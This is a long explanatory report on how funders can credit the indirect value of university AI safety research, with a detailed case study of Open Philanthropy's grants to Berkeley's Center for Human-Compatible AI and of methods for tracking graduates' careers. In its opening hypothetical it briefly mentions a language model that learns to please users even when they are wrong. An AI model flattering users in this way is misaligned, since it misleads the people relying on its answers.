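# How funders can measure the indirect value of academic AI safety research

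## What indirect value is and why funders struggle to credit it

AI safety research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, and to limit the harm when they don't. Companies, non-profit institutes, government bodies and universities all do it. University safety groups publish papers, some of which contain methods that a company can put straight into a product. These groups also train people who leave for other employers, develop ideas that outsiders use, and make the field easier for new researchers to join. Indirect value is the benefit to the world that comes through these people, these ideas or the growth of the field.

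Suppose a student, Ines, starts a doctorate in one of these groups. Her supervisor has noticed that a language model trained on people's approval learns to please its user even when the user is wrong. The group names this failure, and in her third year Ines publishes a training method that reduces it. An engineer from a company hears her explain the problem at a summer school. The engineer's team later builds its own, quite different fix and publishes nothing. Ines finishes with three papers and joins the safety team of another company, where she trains two newcomers. A younger student in her old department, who had thought safety was a fringe interest, sees where Ines ended up and picks a safety topic.

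A publication count records three papers with the university's address on them. If the funder also counts citations, it picks up later papers, but only those that cite one of the three. Neither count includes the engineer's fix, the job, the newcomers or the younger student. Ines's later papers are counted, but under her new employer's name.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has helped its founding donors give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

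### People, ideas and a larger field

If a company applies the training method from Ines's paper to its own model, it is using the group's result directly, so the benefit doesn't count as indirect value. The engineer's fix does count, because it drew on the problem and its name rather than the method. This is the ideas channel, also called concept uptake, in which people outside the group use its idea, term, problem statement or benchmark. One paper can produce both kinds of benefit, sometimes at the same company.

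The people channel is the value that comes from what students and postdocs do after they leave. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the usual reason for valuing it, known as the multiplier argument. Someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to spend a whole career in the field has added almost a second career to their own. The argument depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and how readily such friends change course. Professors give up less research time to train people, since supervising a doctorate is both research and training. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that an academic can spend most of their time on research and still teach or train dozens of students, though one who cares little for mentoring won't develop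 much talent.

The growth of the field as a whole is the hardest indirect value to tie to any one group. Field-building is work that increases the number, skill or standing of the people researching a subject; Coefficient Giving calls much of it capacity building. Standing matters because academics used to avoid the topic. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer (which Coefficient Giving largely funds), the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics thought alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) "very fringe". When a respected professor works on a fringe topic, it becomes a little more accepted, and students who never meet that professor may then choose to work on it.

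The field has grown. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These numbers are rough, because the author guessed each organisation's headcount from its team page, LinkedIn presence and output. One commenter noted that the new edition had revised the historical figures upwards, and suggested that the true technical total might be one and a half times to twice the stated one. The author replied that the new edition covers more organisations, and that its simpler model assigns each organisation its current staff for every year since its founding, which inflates the early figures. According to 80,000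 Hours, two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that around 2,000 people will pass through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, so the analysis's count, which dates from September 2025, is probably already too low.

Even an exact total would not show how much of the growth was due to universities. The *Growth Analysis* lists people by current employer, so when Ines changes jobs, she moves to another row and the total stays the same. Field-building also doesn't explain all of the growth. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation, attributes some of it to the surge of interest that followed large language models.

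### Why university groups are a hard case

Academic AI safety groups are small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and 10 at MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The entries that clearly belong to universities, excluding a student club, add up to about 125 people, roughly a fifth of the technical total. In a group of ten, one or two people's careers can determine whether the group looks successful.

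Indirect benefits are also slow to appear. A doctorate takes about five years, so a three-year grant comes up for renewal before the first student it paid for has a job. A three-month training fellowship can have placements to report within the year. This difference in timing is enough to make a funder who compares the two on recent placements favour the fellowship.

Researchers' affiliations overlap and change. The *Growth Analysis* lists Krueger's group under Cambridge, while Transformer lists him at the University of Montreal. In a single year, a student like Ines might hold a university place, a summer internship at a company and a non-profit fellowship, and all three organisations can list her as an alumna. Organisations' histories overlap too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had earlier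 worked at OpenAI.

Openness also makes indirect value hard to credit, because anyone can read a public paper without needing a licence or leaving a record. Companies now leave less public evidence of the research they use than they once did. Transformer reports that from around 2022 firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee describes the review process there as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. If the engineer who heard Ines speak works at such a company, a citation to her work may never appear.

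Pay and access to advanced models draw graduates to the same companies. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and many researchers believe they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Access varies within companies, however, and some employees told Transformer they have little more than academics do. So the university pays for the training, but another organisation gets credit for much of the benefit.

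### What funders need a measure for

A philanthropy has to decide whether to renew a grant, and which of several grants does the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has no single metric of value and has poor feedback loops: an unprofitable company eventually runs out of money and closes, but nothing comparable moves charitable money towards better uses. When a cause has a natural measure, such as the level of lead in people's blood, the funder can use it to guide its grants. When the goal is to lower the chance of a catastrophe, it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking the options against one another. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from the same funder, its staff also learn from what past grants did or didn't achieve and from private information about grantees.

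The speed at which funders make grants limits which measures are useful to them. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, and the funder approved one initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. An indicator that takes five years to mature cannot inform a decision made that quickly, but it can still inform strategy. Asya's team surveyed people's careers in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to evaluate the grants it had already made.

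A government funder has the same decisions to make and must answer for them to the public. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluating policies and programmes, gives two main reasons to evaluate, learning and accountability, and says that balancing them can be difficult. The National Audit Office or a parliamentary committee may ask what a department achieved with taxpayers' money. A public research funder must also treat applicants alike. It can't easily renew one lab's grant because an official had a good private conversation with its director, and turn down another lab whose director had no such conversation. It needs evidence that every applicant could supply and an outsider could check. That favours standard forms and written criteria, even where a well-informed grantmaker would know more than the form records.

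### Outcome, contribution and counterfactual difference

Both kinds of funder would like some credit for Ines's job on a company's safety team. A public profile may be enough to confirm this outcome, but its cause would still be unknown.

A group contributes to an outcome if it helps bring that outcome about. Suppose the group taught Ines to run training experiments and the company hired her for that skill. It is then reasonable to claim that the group contributed, and an evaluator can test that claim. The UK government guidance describes a method called contribution analysis, in which the evaluator sets out how a programme should lead to its result and gathers a range of evidence on whether it did. This method produces a reasoned argument backed by evidence, but not proof or a precise figure for the size of the effect. In this case, the evidence might include the job advertisement and accounts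 from Ines and the manager who hired her.

The counterfactual difference is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the group. If Ines would otherwise have joined another safety group and reached the same company a year later, the gap is about a year of her work, plus anything she learned better in this group. If she would have gone into advertising software, the gap is much larger, though the funder should still subtract what the company's next-best candidate would have done in her job. The funder also needs to consider what would have happened without the grant. The university might have paid for Ines out of other money, in which case the grant made hardly any difference, even though the group made a large one.

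Experiments are the best way to measure the difference a programme makes. The *Magenta Book* describes trials that randomly assign people to a programme or a control group, so that any other difference between the groups is due to chance. A funder could in principle allocate doctoral places by lottery among equally good applicants, then track both groups for a decade. With groups of ten, however, it would take a very long time to accumulate enough graduates to distinguish an effect from chance.

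In practice, people guess at the difference a program made. 80,000 Hours does this for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Of the 7,000 or more people who have had contact with BlueDot, almost 1,000 now work on safety full time. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those people only around 10% more likely to join the field, that is equivalent to nearly 100 careers. Unlike the count of people now working on safety, which is an outcome, the figure of 100 is an estimate of the difference the courses made, and it is only as good as the assumed 10%. Such differences also can't simply be added up. If Ines would have left the field without her supervisor, and equally without her summer fellowship, each can truthfully claim her whole career, and a funder that sums the claims counts her twice. Credit-sharing formulas are designed to prevent this double counting.

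### Four questions to put to any measure

1. Does the effect show up in the measure at all? A paper count misses the engineer's fix. A survey of alumni misses everyone who doesn't reply, and if the successful ones reply more often, the answers suffer from selection bias.
2. Whose doing was it? Giving each contributor a share of an outcome is called attribution, and Ines had a supervisor, an internship and a fellowship.
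3. Would it have happened anyway?
4. What do people do once the measure brings a reward?

Answering one of these four questions well does not help with the others. For example, a payroll record could prove where Ines works but leave the other three questions unanswered.

The question about rewards goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. He remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control (quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

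Suppose a funder notices that the groups it thinks best also have the most alumni in safety jobs. The pattern is real, because good training helps people get those jobs. The funder announces that renewals will depend on the share of alumni in such jobs. Ines's supervisor can raise her share by teaching better. She can also raise it by admitting only students who have already settled on a safety career, and turning away the physicist who would have needed persuading. She can add summer visitors to the alumni list if they went on to safety jobs, or nudge a graduate towards a company's safety team and away from a teaching post that the funder doesn't count. The share goes up without her having to lie, but the counterfactual difference may well go down, because the students she now admits are the ones most likely to have reached those jobs without her.

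A philanthropy can protect itself a little against gaming by considering placements without telling grantees how much placements count. A public funder has less room to do this, because if it publishes its criteria so that everyone competes on the same terms, applicants know what to aim for before they apply.

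## Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director is Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and the other founding investigators came from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Much of the centre's research is on assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine helps a person but has incomplete information about that person's goals.

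Open Philanthropy then gave Berkeley another $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, a grant record from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, dates this grant to November 2019. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years. Spread evenly, the original grant came to $1.1 million a year and the renewal to $2.4 million, so annual support more than doubled.

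The centre also benefited from grants to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that employs people to work with it. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, BERI received $250,000 in January 2019 to hire machine learning engineers for the collaboration. Longterm Wiki's copies of grant text, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, add $705,000 for further joint work and $1,050,000 for interns. A cost per graduate based only on the three Berkeley grants would leave out this additional funding of about $2 million.

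### Why the funder wanted a centre

Open Philanthropy gave three field-building reasons for the first grant. It expected the centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to discuss and learn about AI safety, so that more of them would work on it. It thought researchers already in the field might spend more of their time on safety and do better work. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure AI safety's place within machine learning and AI as a whole.

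These three claims about indirect value need different evidence. To find out whether more people entered the field, an evaluator would look for researchers who changed topic and ask what they would have done otherwise. To find out whether established researchers spent more time on safety, the evaluator would compare how they divided their weeks before and after 2016. Assessing the subject's standing would require the opinions of people who may have no connection to the center.

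Open Philanthropy also drew on the history of philanthropy to support the grant. It was studying how philanthropists had built other fields, and its impression was that successful efforts very commonly included new academic centres. This is only weak support for the grant, because if unsuccessful efforts funded centres just as often, the pattern is not evidence that centres help.

Open Philanthropy had a stronger argument that the centre itself depended on its money. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this was already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't plan to announce the centre without substantial new money. It knew of no other donor likely to give that much in the near future. But Russell had also applied for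 a National Science Foundation grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision. If he had won that grant, the centre might have opened anyway, a little later.

Open Philanthropy also provided most of the centre's philanthropic funding afterwards. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts its contribution by June 2022 at over $17.1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given just under $780,000 by then, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000, so about 95% of the three donors' money came from Open Philanthropy. Credit is therefore fairly easy to divide among these donors, but harder to divide between them and a university that already employed the professors.

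### The 50% forecast

With its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisors would consider the centre's reputation in the field reasonably good. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the funder had started recording such forecasts early that year so that it could later check how accurate its implicit predictions had been.

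In an internal document that Open Philanthropy later published in part, staff member Luke Muehlhauser argued that a funder might never know whether its grant caused a success, but it can check whether its predictions came true. This justification for forecasting suits field-building well. A forecast with a date and a number also stops a grantmaker from quietly lowering its standard for success after seeing the results.

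But this forecast measures field-building poorly, because neither the part about spending nor the part about reputation measures how many people enter the field. A centre can spend $2 million a year without persuading a single researcher to change topic. The $2 million bar was also modest, because Russell had estimated that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The part about reputation is closer to the hope of making safety a normal part of AI research, but it required a good opinion from only one of the advisors the funder had chosen, so it became easier to meet as the funder consulted more of them.

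The funder could also influence the result by giving more money. Its first grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so the centre had to raise nearly as much again or spend the grant early to reach $2 million. In July 2017, inside the two-year window, the funder gave BERI a grant for work with the centre. The forecast does not specify whether the centre's spending includes the wages of BERI employees who work there.

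The centre reportedly spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and $2 million in 2019. If so, it probably missed the spending threshold in August 2018 and reached it about a year late. Because the forecast required both conditions, it would have been false even if every advisor admired the centre. That would be a harsh way to judge a new university group, which may do well to hire slowly. If renewal had depended on the forecast, spending faster would have been the simplest way for the centre to qualify.

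Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the result of the Berkeley forecast. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the funder's review of its own predictions, gives only totals and a few examples, which do not include that forecast. One example, a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, is similar in form. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring and 743 had been marked true or false. Staff usually score a grant's predictions when they investigate its renewal, so someone may well have scored the Berkeley forecast in 2021, but 115 of the predictions ready for scoring had been marked "not assessed" and another 487 were overdue.

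The totals can't replace the missing result. Prieto's main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The funder averaged 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. The Berkeley forecast was 50%, so it scores 0.25 whether it came true, (1 − 0.5)², or not, (0 − 0.5)². On its own, that score can't show whether the forecaster judged well. An outsider would still need the individual result to know whether the centre reached the bar.

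Prieto also warned that the person who makes a prediction typically scores it, and may unconsciously interpret an ambiguous one in their own favor. A 50% prediction gets the same accuracy score whether or not it comes true, but a grantmaker might still want the grant to succeed, and "reasonably good reputation" is vague enough to be read generously.

### What the centre told its donors

The centre's progress reports contain much more detail. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) covers mid-2020 to the end of 2021. Russell counted 54 papers, 13 podcast episodes and five newsletters, and wrote that six students had completed PhDs and accepted positions at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and the self-driving car company Cruise. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) covers May 2022 to April 2023 and lists 32 papers by student researchers and four completed PhDs. It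 was still the report on the centre's website in August 2026. No later one seems to exist, so donors at large have no public account of roughly the last three years of the renewal.

The paper counts can't show whether output rose or fell, because they cover different groups. The 54 papers in 18 months, or 36 a year, came from the centre's researchers generally, while the 32 came only from students. Counting also gives very different papers equal weight. The list for 2020–21 includes work on why optimal policies tend to seek power, which is plainly about safety, and a general framework for combining several learners in deep reinforcement learning, which many AI labs might have written.

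The centre had submitted most of its papers to the most selective mainstream AI conferences, and Russell believed that they had helped make AI safety respectable there. This is plausible, since most reviewers at those conferences work outside the safety field. But a reviewer may accept a paper for its mathematics without caring about the safety problem that motivated it, and Russell offered no evidence that opinions had changed.

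On recruitment, he reported about 25 PhD students and said the centre's 2021 workshop drew more than 150 people from over 100 institutions. Attendance shows that people had a chance to learn about safety. To tell whether the workshop enlarged the field, a funder would also need to know how many attendees were new to the subject and what they worked on afterwards.

### Six placements, counted three ways

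The six placements, which look like the firmest evidence of the centre's indirect value, involved five new PhDs and one departing postdoc. The summary wrongly describes all six people as students who completed PhDs. The detailed entry for Oregon State is about Karthika Mohan, who was finishing a postdoc. CHAI described her the same way in its 2021 notice about departing members, and her doctorate is from UCLA.

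The table below sorts their first jobs by three definitions, based on Russell's entries and the short biographies in CHAI's *Our People*. A "safety research job" here means one whose main subject is making AI systems safe.

| Person | Left the centre as | First job | Research job | Academic job | Safety research job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | PhD graduate | Research scientist, DeepMind | Yes | No | Yes |
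| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | PhD graduate | Assistant professor, MIT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | PhD graduate | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Vael Gates | PhD graduate | Postdoc, Stanford | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Karthika Mohan | Postdoc | Assistant professor, Oregon State | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Thanard Kurutach | PhD graduate | Research scientist or engineer, Cruise | Probably | No | No |
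| **Total, all six** | | | **5–6** | **4** | **2–5** |
| **Total, PhD graduates only** | | | **4–5** | **3** | **2–4** |

Shah and Hadfield-Menell are the clear cases. Shah joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. Hadfield-Menell had worked at Berkeley on aligning AI with human values, including a model of when a robot will let a person switch it off. He leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT.

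Whether to count the borderline researchers depends on how a funder defines safety. Gilbert studied the ethical and political problems that arise when organisations hand decisions to machine learning, and argued for developing advanced AI democratically. A funder worried about catastrophe might call that AI ethics, while one with a wider view of safety would include it. Gates planned an ethnography of AI researchers, which could help people build the safety field but wouldn't itself make a system safer. Mohan's listed interests are causal inference, graphical models and AI safety, so whether to count her depends on how much of her time goes to AI safety.

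Whether Kurutach's job at Cruise counts as research depends on his title. Russell called him a research scientist, but CHAI's notice listed him as a research engineer, which a strict definition of research might exclude even though the work is the same. His thesis was on learning and planning with models. Cruise needed its cars to be safe, but nothing in these descriptions indicates that he worked on AI safety research in the sense the funder had in mind.

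Depending on the counting rule, the same six people give a total from two to six. Dropping Mohan because she wasn't a student lowers most of the totals, but it raises the strict safety share from two in six to two in five. Someone who wanted only lasting academic posts might count assistant professors and would also get two, but those two are Hadfield-Menell and Mohan and exclude Shah.

The funder's reasons for the grant can help it choose a definition. If the aim is to make safety a normal academic subject, Hadfield-Menell's professorship matters a great deal, because a professor teaches, recruits students and lends the subject some respectability. If the aim is more safety research wherever it happens, Shah's job should count just as much. Counting all research jobs serves neither aim well, since a good computer science department places most of its graduates in research whether or not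 anyone there cares about safety. A funder should settle the definition before it sees the names, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the one that makes the grant look good.

The result also depends on the date of the count. In the September 2026 copy of its alumni list, CHAI lists Gates as head of community at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and Gilbert as chief executive of a company called Hortus AI. The number of academics among the six has fallen from four to two. Judging by its title, Gates's new job isn't research, so a count of everyone working for safety organisations would include it but a count of safety research jobs would not. Even the later count may be inaccurate, because the list is partly out of date. Hadfield-Menell's biography, for instance, still describes him as about to start at MIT in July 2021.

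Other people who left aren't among the six. Research engineer Steven Wang went to a master's course at ETH Zurich, and Cody Wild, also a research engineer, went to Google Research. Leaving them out makes sense if the total is meant to cover only PhDs, but then Mohan shouldn't be in it. Jaime Fernández Fisac became an assistant professor at Princeton in July 2021, within the reporting period. He had left Berkeley in 2018 and worked at the self-driving car company Waymo in between, so a count of first jobs doesn't include his professorship, which looks like one of the centre's better academic outcomes.

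The centre can't have drawn Hadfield-Menell, Shah or Gilbert to Berkeley, because they began their doctorates in 2013, 2014 and 2015, before it opened, but it may well have changed what they did there. According to CHAI's biography of Shah, he started out in program synthesis (the automatic writing of computer programs) and joined the centre in his fourth year, after he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. Something else had persuaded him, but the centre gave him colleagues and a place to do the work. This fits the funder's hope that people already interested would do more and better safety research, but it is only one case.

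### When a graduate starts an organisation

The four graduates in Russell's 2023 report show a different weakness in placement counts. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Paria Rashidinejad became a postdoc at Berkeley AI Research, the larger lab that houses CHAI. CHAI still lists her as a research fellow working with Russell. Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, which he had founded.

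A placement table records one job each for Rashidinejad and Gleave. Rashidinejad stayed in the same lab with the same mentor, while Gleave went on to lead a new organisation that could employ other researchers, run its own projects and offer work to later graduates. Gates has a job there that might not exist if Gleave had joined DeepMind.

Crediting the centre with everyone FAR.AI employs would overstate the centre's effect. Some of them would have worked on safety elsewhere, and FAR.AI also depends on its donors and on the people who helped to build it. A funder could also count people twice, since the 2020–21 figures already include Gates as a Stanford placement. Research output overlaps too. Russell presented a method for beating superhuman Go programs as one of the centre's results, but FAR.AI could reasonably claim it as well, because Gleave is the paper's second author.

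An evaluator would do better to record a new organisation separately, with its founders, starting year, main funders and work. The evaluator could reassess it after a few years, when it is clearer whether the organisation lasted and what its staff would otherwise have been doing. Gleave would still count as one person in the placement table, and the evaluator would not have to treat an organisation as worth a fixed number of jobs.

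Even a generous placement table can omit the founder of a safety organization. CHAI lists Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as a PhD student there from 2018 to 2022, but neither report includes him among its graduates. Both also omit Smitha Milli, who left in 2022 and went on to Meta. This may be because the first report stops at the end of December 2021 and the second starts its count in May 2022, so anyone who finished in between would be left out of both. It is also unclear how much credit CHAI should get for Hendrycks's career. His papers in the 2022 report have Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt as co-authors, and neither is on CHAI's list of faculty.

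### The renewal

Open Philanthropy used very little of this evidence in its public case for the renewal. It wrote that the larger, multi-year commitment would enable the centre to expand its research and student training on potential risks from advanced AI. It didn't mention papers, graduates, spin-offs or advisors' opinions, or return to the 2016 forecast. In a final line, it noted that the grant amount changed in April 2024. The three Berkeley grants now total $17.7 million, compared with the total of just over $17.1 million published on the EA Forum in 2022, so the change was probably an increase of up to $600,000. Open Philanthropy gave no public reason for it.

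Open Philanthropy may still have had good evidence. Prieto described internal write-ups that typically contain the case for a grant, doubts about it and sometimes new predictions. Staff could also have spoken to students, advisors and Russell. The finished report with the six placements came out in April 2022, too late for them to have relied on it, although they may have known about some of the jobs earlier. Outsiders can see that Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to double its annual support, but not whether graduates' careers influenced that decision.

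This matters to other donors, who have to judge the centre from what is public. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, recommended the centre. To show that the centre was building the field, Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* cited the centre's interns, its 25 to 30 PhD students, and alumni who had "placed very well" at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. A donor would still need to know what the alumni work on and whether they would be doing that work if the centre had never opened.

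## Where trained researchers go, by payroll record, public profile and alumni survey

The Berkeley centre's two progress reports name ten people who left, few enough for one person to look up in an afternoon. A philanthropy with hundreds of alumni, or a government with many thousands, needs a method that takes less time per person. Funders can link university payrolls to tax records, read people's public profiles, or survey them. Payroll records cover the most people but contain the least about their work. In a survey, funders can ask about the work in any detail, but many people won't reply.

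### From grant payroll to tax record

UMETRICS, a database hosted by the Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan, records what American universities spend from their research grants and whom they pay. *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence* (Lane, Owen-Smith and Weinberg, 2024) puts its coverage at more than 535,000 grants and 864,000 employees, on campuses that account for about 41% of federal research spending at universities.

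A grant payroll shows who worked in a lab, but not where they went next. To find that out, researchers link it to confidential government data. Jiang, Staudt and Weinberg (2023), in *A Tale of Two Fields?*, did this in five steps:

1. They used the job titles in the grant records to pick out the graduate students.
2. They matched each student to a dissertation in the ProQuest database, which gave them the field and the year of the degree.
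3. The Census Bureau used details such as name and date of birth to assign each person an internal key. This matching is probabilistic, so the researchers kept only people with exactly one key.
4. The key led them to each person's W-2 forms, on which US employers report an employee's pay to the tax authorities. Each form carries the employer's tax number.
5. They looked up that number in the Bureau's register of businesses to find the employer's industry.

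The great strength of this method is that it doesn't depend on former students responding to surveys. If Ines, the student from the earlier example, had been paid from a grant while earning her doctorate at an American university, she could be in the data even without staying in touch with her department.

*Wrapping it up in a person* (Zolas, Goldschlag and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) used an earlier version of the linkage to follow 3,197 people whom eight large Midwestern public universities had paid from research grants. All of them received doctorates between 2009 and 2011 and then left to work elsewhere. In the year after they left, 57.1% were in academia, 38.7% in industry and 4.1% in government. About 17% of the whole group worked for firms that do research and development, compared with 10.8% of the US workforce.

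The graduates also tended to join large, well-paying employers. The median workplace that hired them had 1,084 employees and paid over $90,000 per worker, compared with 73 employees and about $33,000 for the country as a whole. Roughly 22% stayed in the state where they had trained. Among those who went into industry, mathematicians and computer scientists earned the most, almost $90,000 on average.

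Zolas and colleagues took these results as consistent with the view that knowledge leaves universities mainly through the people who carry it with them, which this report calls the people channel. But they called the study descriptive and used the US workforce only as a benchmark, since people who finish doctorates would probably have found better-paid jobs than average even without a research grant.

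Jiang and colleagues studied a larger sample, 12,450 people who received science and engineering doctorates from 24 universities between 2004 and 2015. Of these, 46.6% started in industry, 40.2% in postdocs and 13.3% in faculty jobs. Their "industry" includes government and non-profit organisations, so the closest comparison in the 2015 study is industry and government together, 42.8%. The split between postdocs and faculty is partly a guess, because W-2 forms don't list job titles. The researchers counted academics as faculty if they earned at least one standard deviation more than the average postdoc in their field, and as postdocs otherwise, so they would have counted a badly paid assistant professor as a postdoc.

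Lane and colleagues have since applied the method to AI. They started with 3,143 leaders of National Science Foundation grants who had presented at major AI conferences, and used grant records to connect them to more than 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. A pilot in Ohio links people like these to state employment records. According to IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas*, the National Science Foundation has awarded $10 million to extend the project, first to New Jersey and then to another eight to ten states.

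A safety funder could borrow the first step by starting with the grant leaders who publish on AI safety, then using payroll records to find the students, engineers and research staff who worked with them, including those who never appear as authors. This would give a much fuller list of the people a group trained than its publications do, but it wouldn't show which of them went on to work on safety.

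### What a tax form can't show about safety

The industry code describes the employer, so everyone at a company gets the same one. Ines's W-2 would look the same whether she tested models for dangerous behaviour or made the company's advertisements more effective. Since Jiang and colleagues put non-profits and companies in one category, a graduate who joined the non-profit METR would count as an industry placement, just like one who joined a bank.

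Industry codes don't work well even for AI. When Texas applied a new federal AI code in February 2024, it found 298 firms with 1,021 workers in the entire state, according to Lane and colleagues. Safety is a much smaller subject, and many of its researchers work inside companies that do other things, so a safety code would probably do worse. The Ohio pilot sorts grants by subject and jobs by sector. The subject closest to safety is "Privacy, Trust & Security", which could include much ordinary computer security. The sectors are as broad as manufacturing and finance.

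Jiang and colleagues came closer to capturing the content of people's jobs by measuring how relevant each dissertation was to each industry. They found the 1,000 US patents with text most similar to the dissertation's, traced the patents to the firms that owned them, and added up the similarity by industry. Graduates whose dissertations were one standard deviation more relevant to an industry were roughly 16% more likely, relative to the baseline, to start work there, and they earned 3.4% more.

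For safety, though, patents are a poor basis for comparison. A dissertation about why models flatter their users might resemble patents on training language models, so it would look relevant to the software industry whichever team the graduate joined. Replacing the patents with safety papers would help with employers that publish, but some frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, restrict what their staff can publish. Either way, the measure would describe how well a thesis matches an employer, but the funder wants to know what work the graduate does there.

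Some safety researchers would also be missing. The Census data do not follow people who leave the United States, and Jiang and colleagues kept only those with US earnings in each of the first three years after their degree. This would exclude a British graduate who went home. It would most likely also exclude someone who lived on a personal research grant for a year, because that money usually isn't paid as wages on a W-2. Excluding grant recipients matters more in AI safety than in chemistry, because many safety researchers work independently.

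The Census Bureau also reviews results before release to prevent anyone from identifying a person from them, and a table of where one lab's six graduates went would be very unlikely to pass. The data are years old when published. The 2023 paper covers tax records up to 2018, when AI safety was much smaller than it is now. Payroll data are close to useless to a funder deciding on a renewal next month, but a government could learn a lot from them about whether ten years of AI grants trained people for the wider economy.

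Payroll records have an advantage when a measure is tied to rewards, because a university can't easily invent someone's wages. Lane and colleagues suggest that economic results may be harder to game than publication counts. They also suggest treating the extra pay of people with AI research experience as a kind of return on public investment. That may suit a government that wants growth, but a safety funder that adopted it would reward groups for sending graduates to whichever employer pays most. A non-profit that evaluates models would look like a worse placement than a trading firm.

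### Reading public profiles

Public profiles are quicker to use than payroll records and usually include a job title. *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop where the economist Lee Branstetter suggested using LinkedIn to follow students and postdocs in AI. Diane Coyle, another economist there, worried that methods like his and the payroll approach took too many resources to scale up, and stressed that measurements need to be timely as well as accurate.

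The largest set of profiles of this kind in AI safety comes from fellowships, which are short training programmes outside the normal degree system. Results from fellowships shouldn't be applied to university groups, or the reverse, because a fellowship picks people who already want to work on safety, while a doctoral group has years to change someone's mind. The fellowships are useful here because they publish more data, and because anyone tracking a university group's alumni will run into the same problems.

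Clay (2026), in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, analysed 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight into a job. The largest group, 218, came from MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Another 118 came from GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, and 84 from ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. Clay found people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, extracted information with AI tools, and judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety.

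Clay put the share still working in AI safety at around 80%, most of them in non-profits. Several readers were surprised that it was so high. When one asked how he had defined safety work, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He called the figure directional, which seems right.

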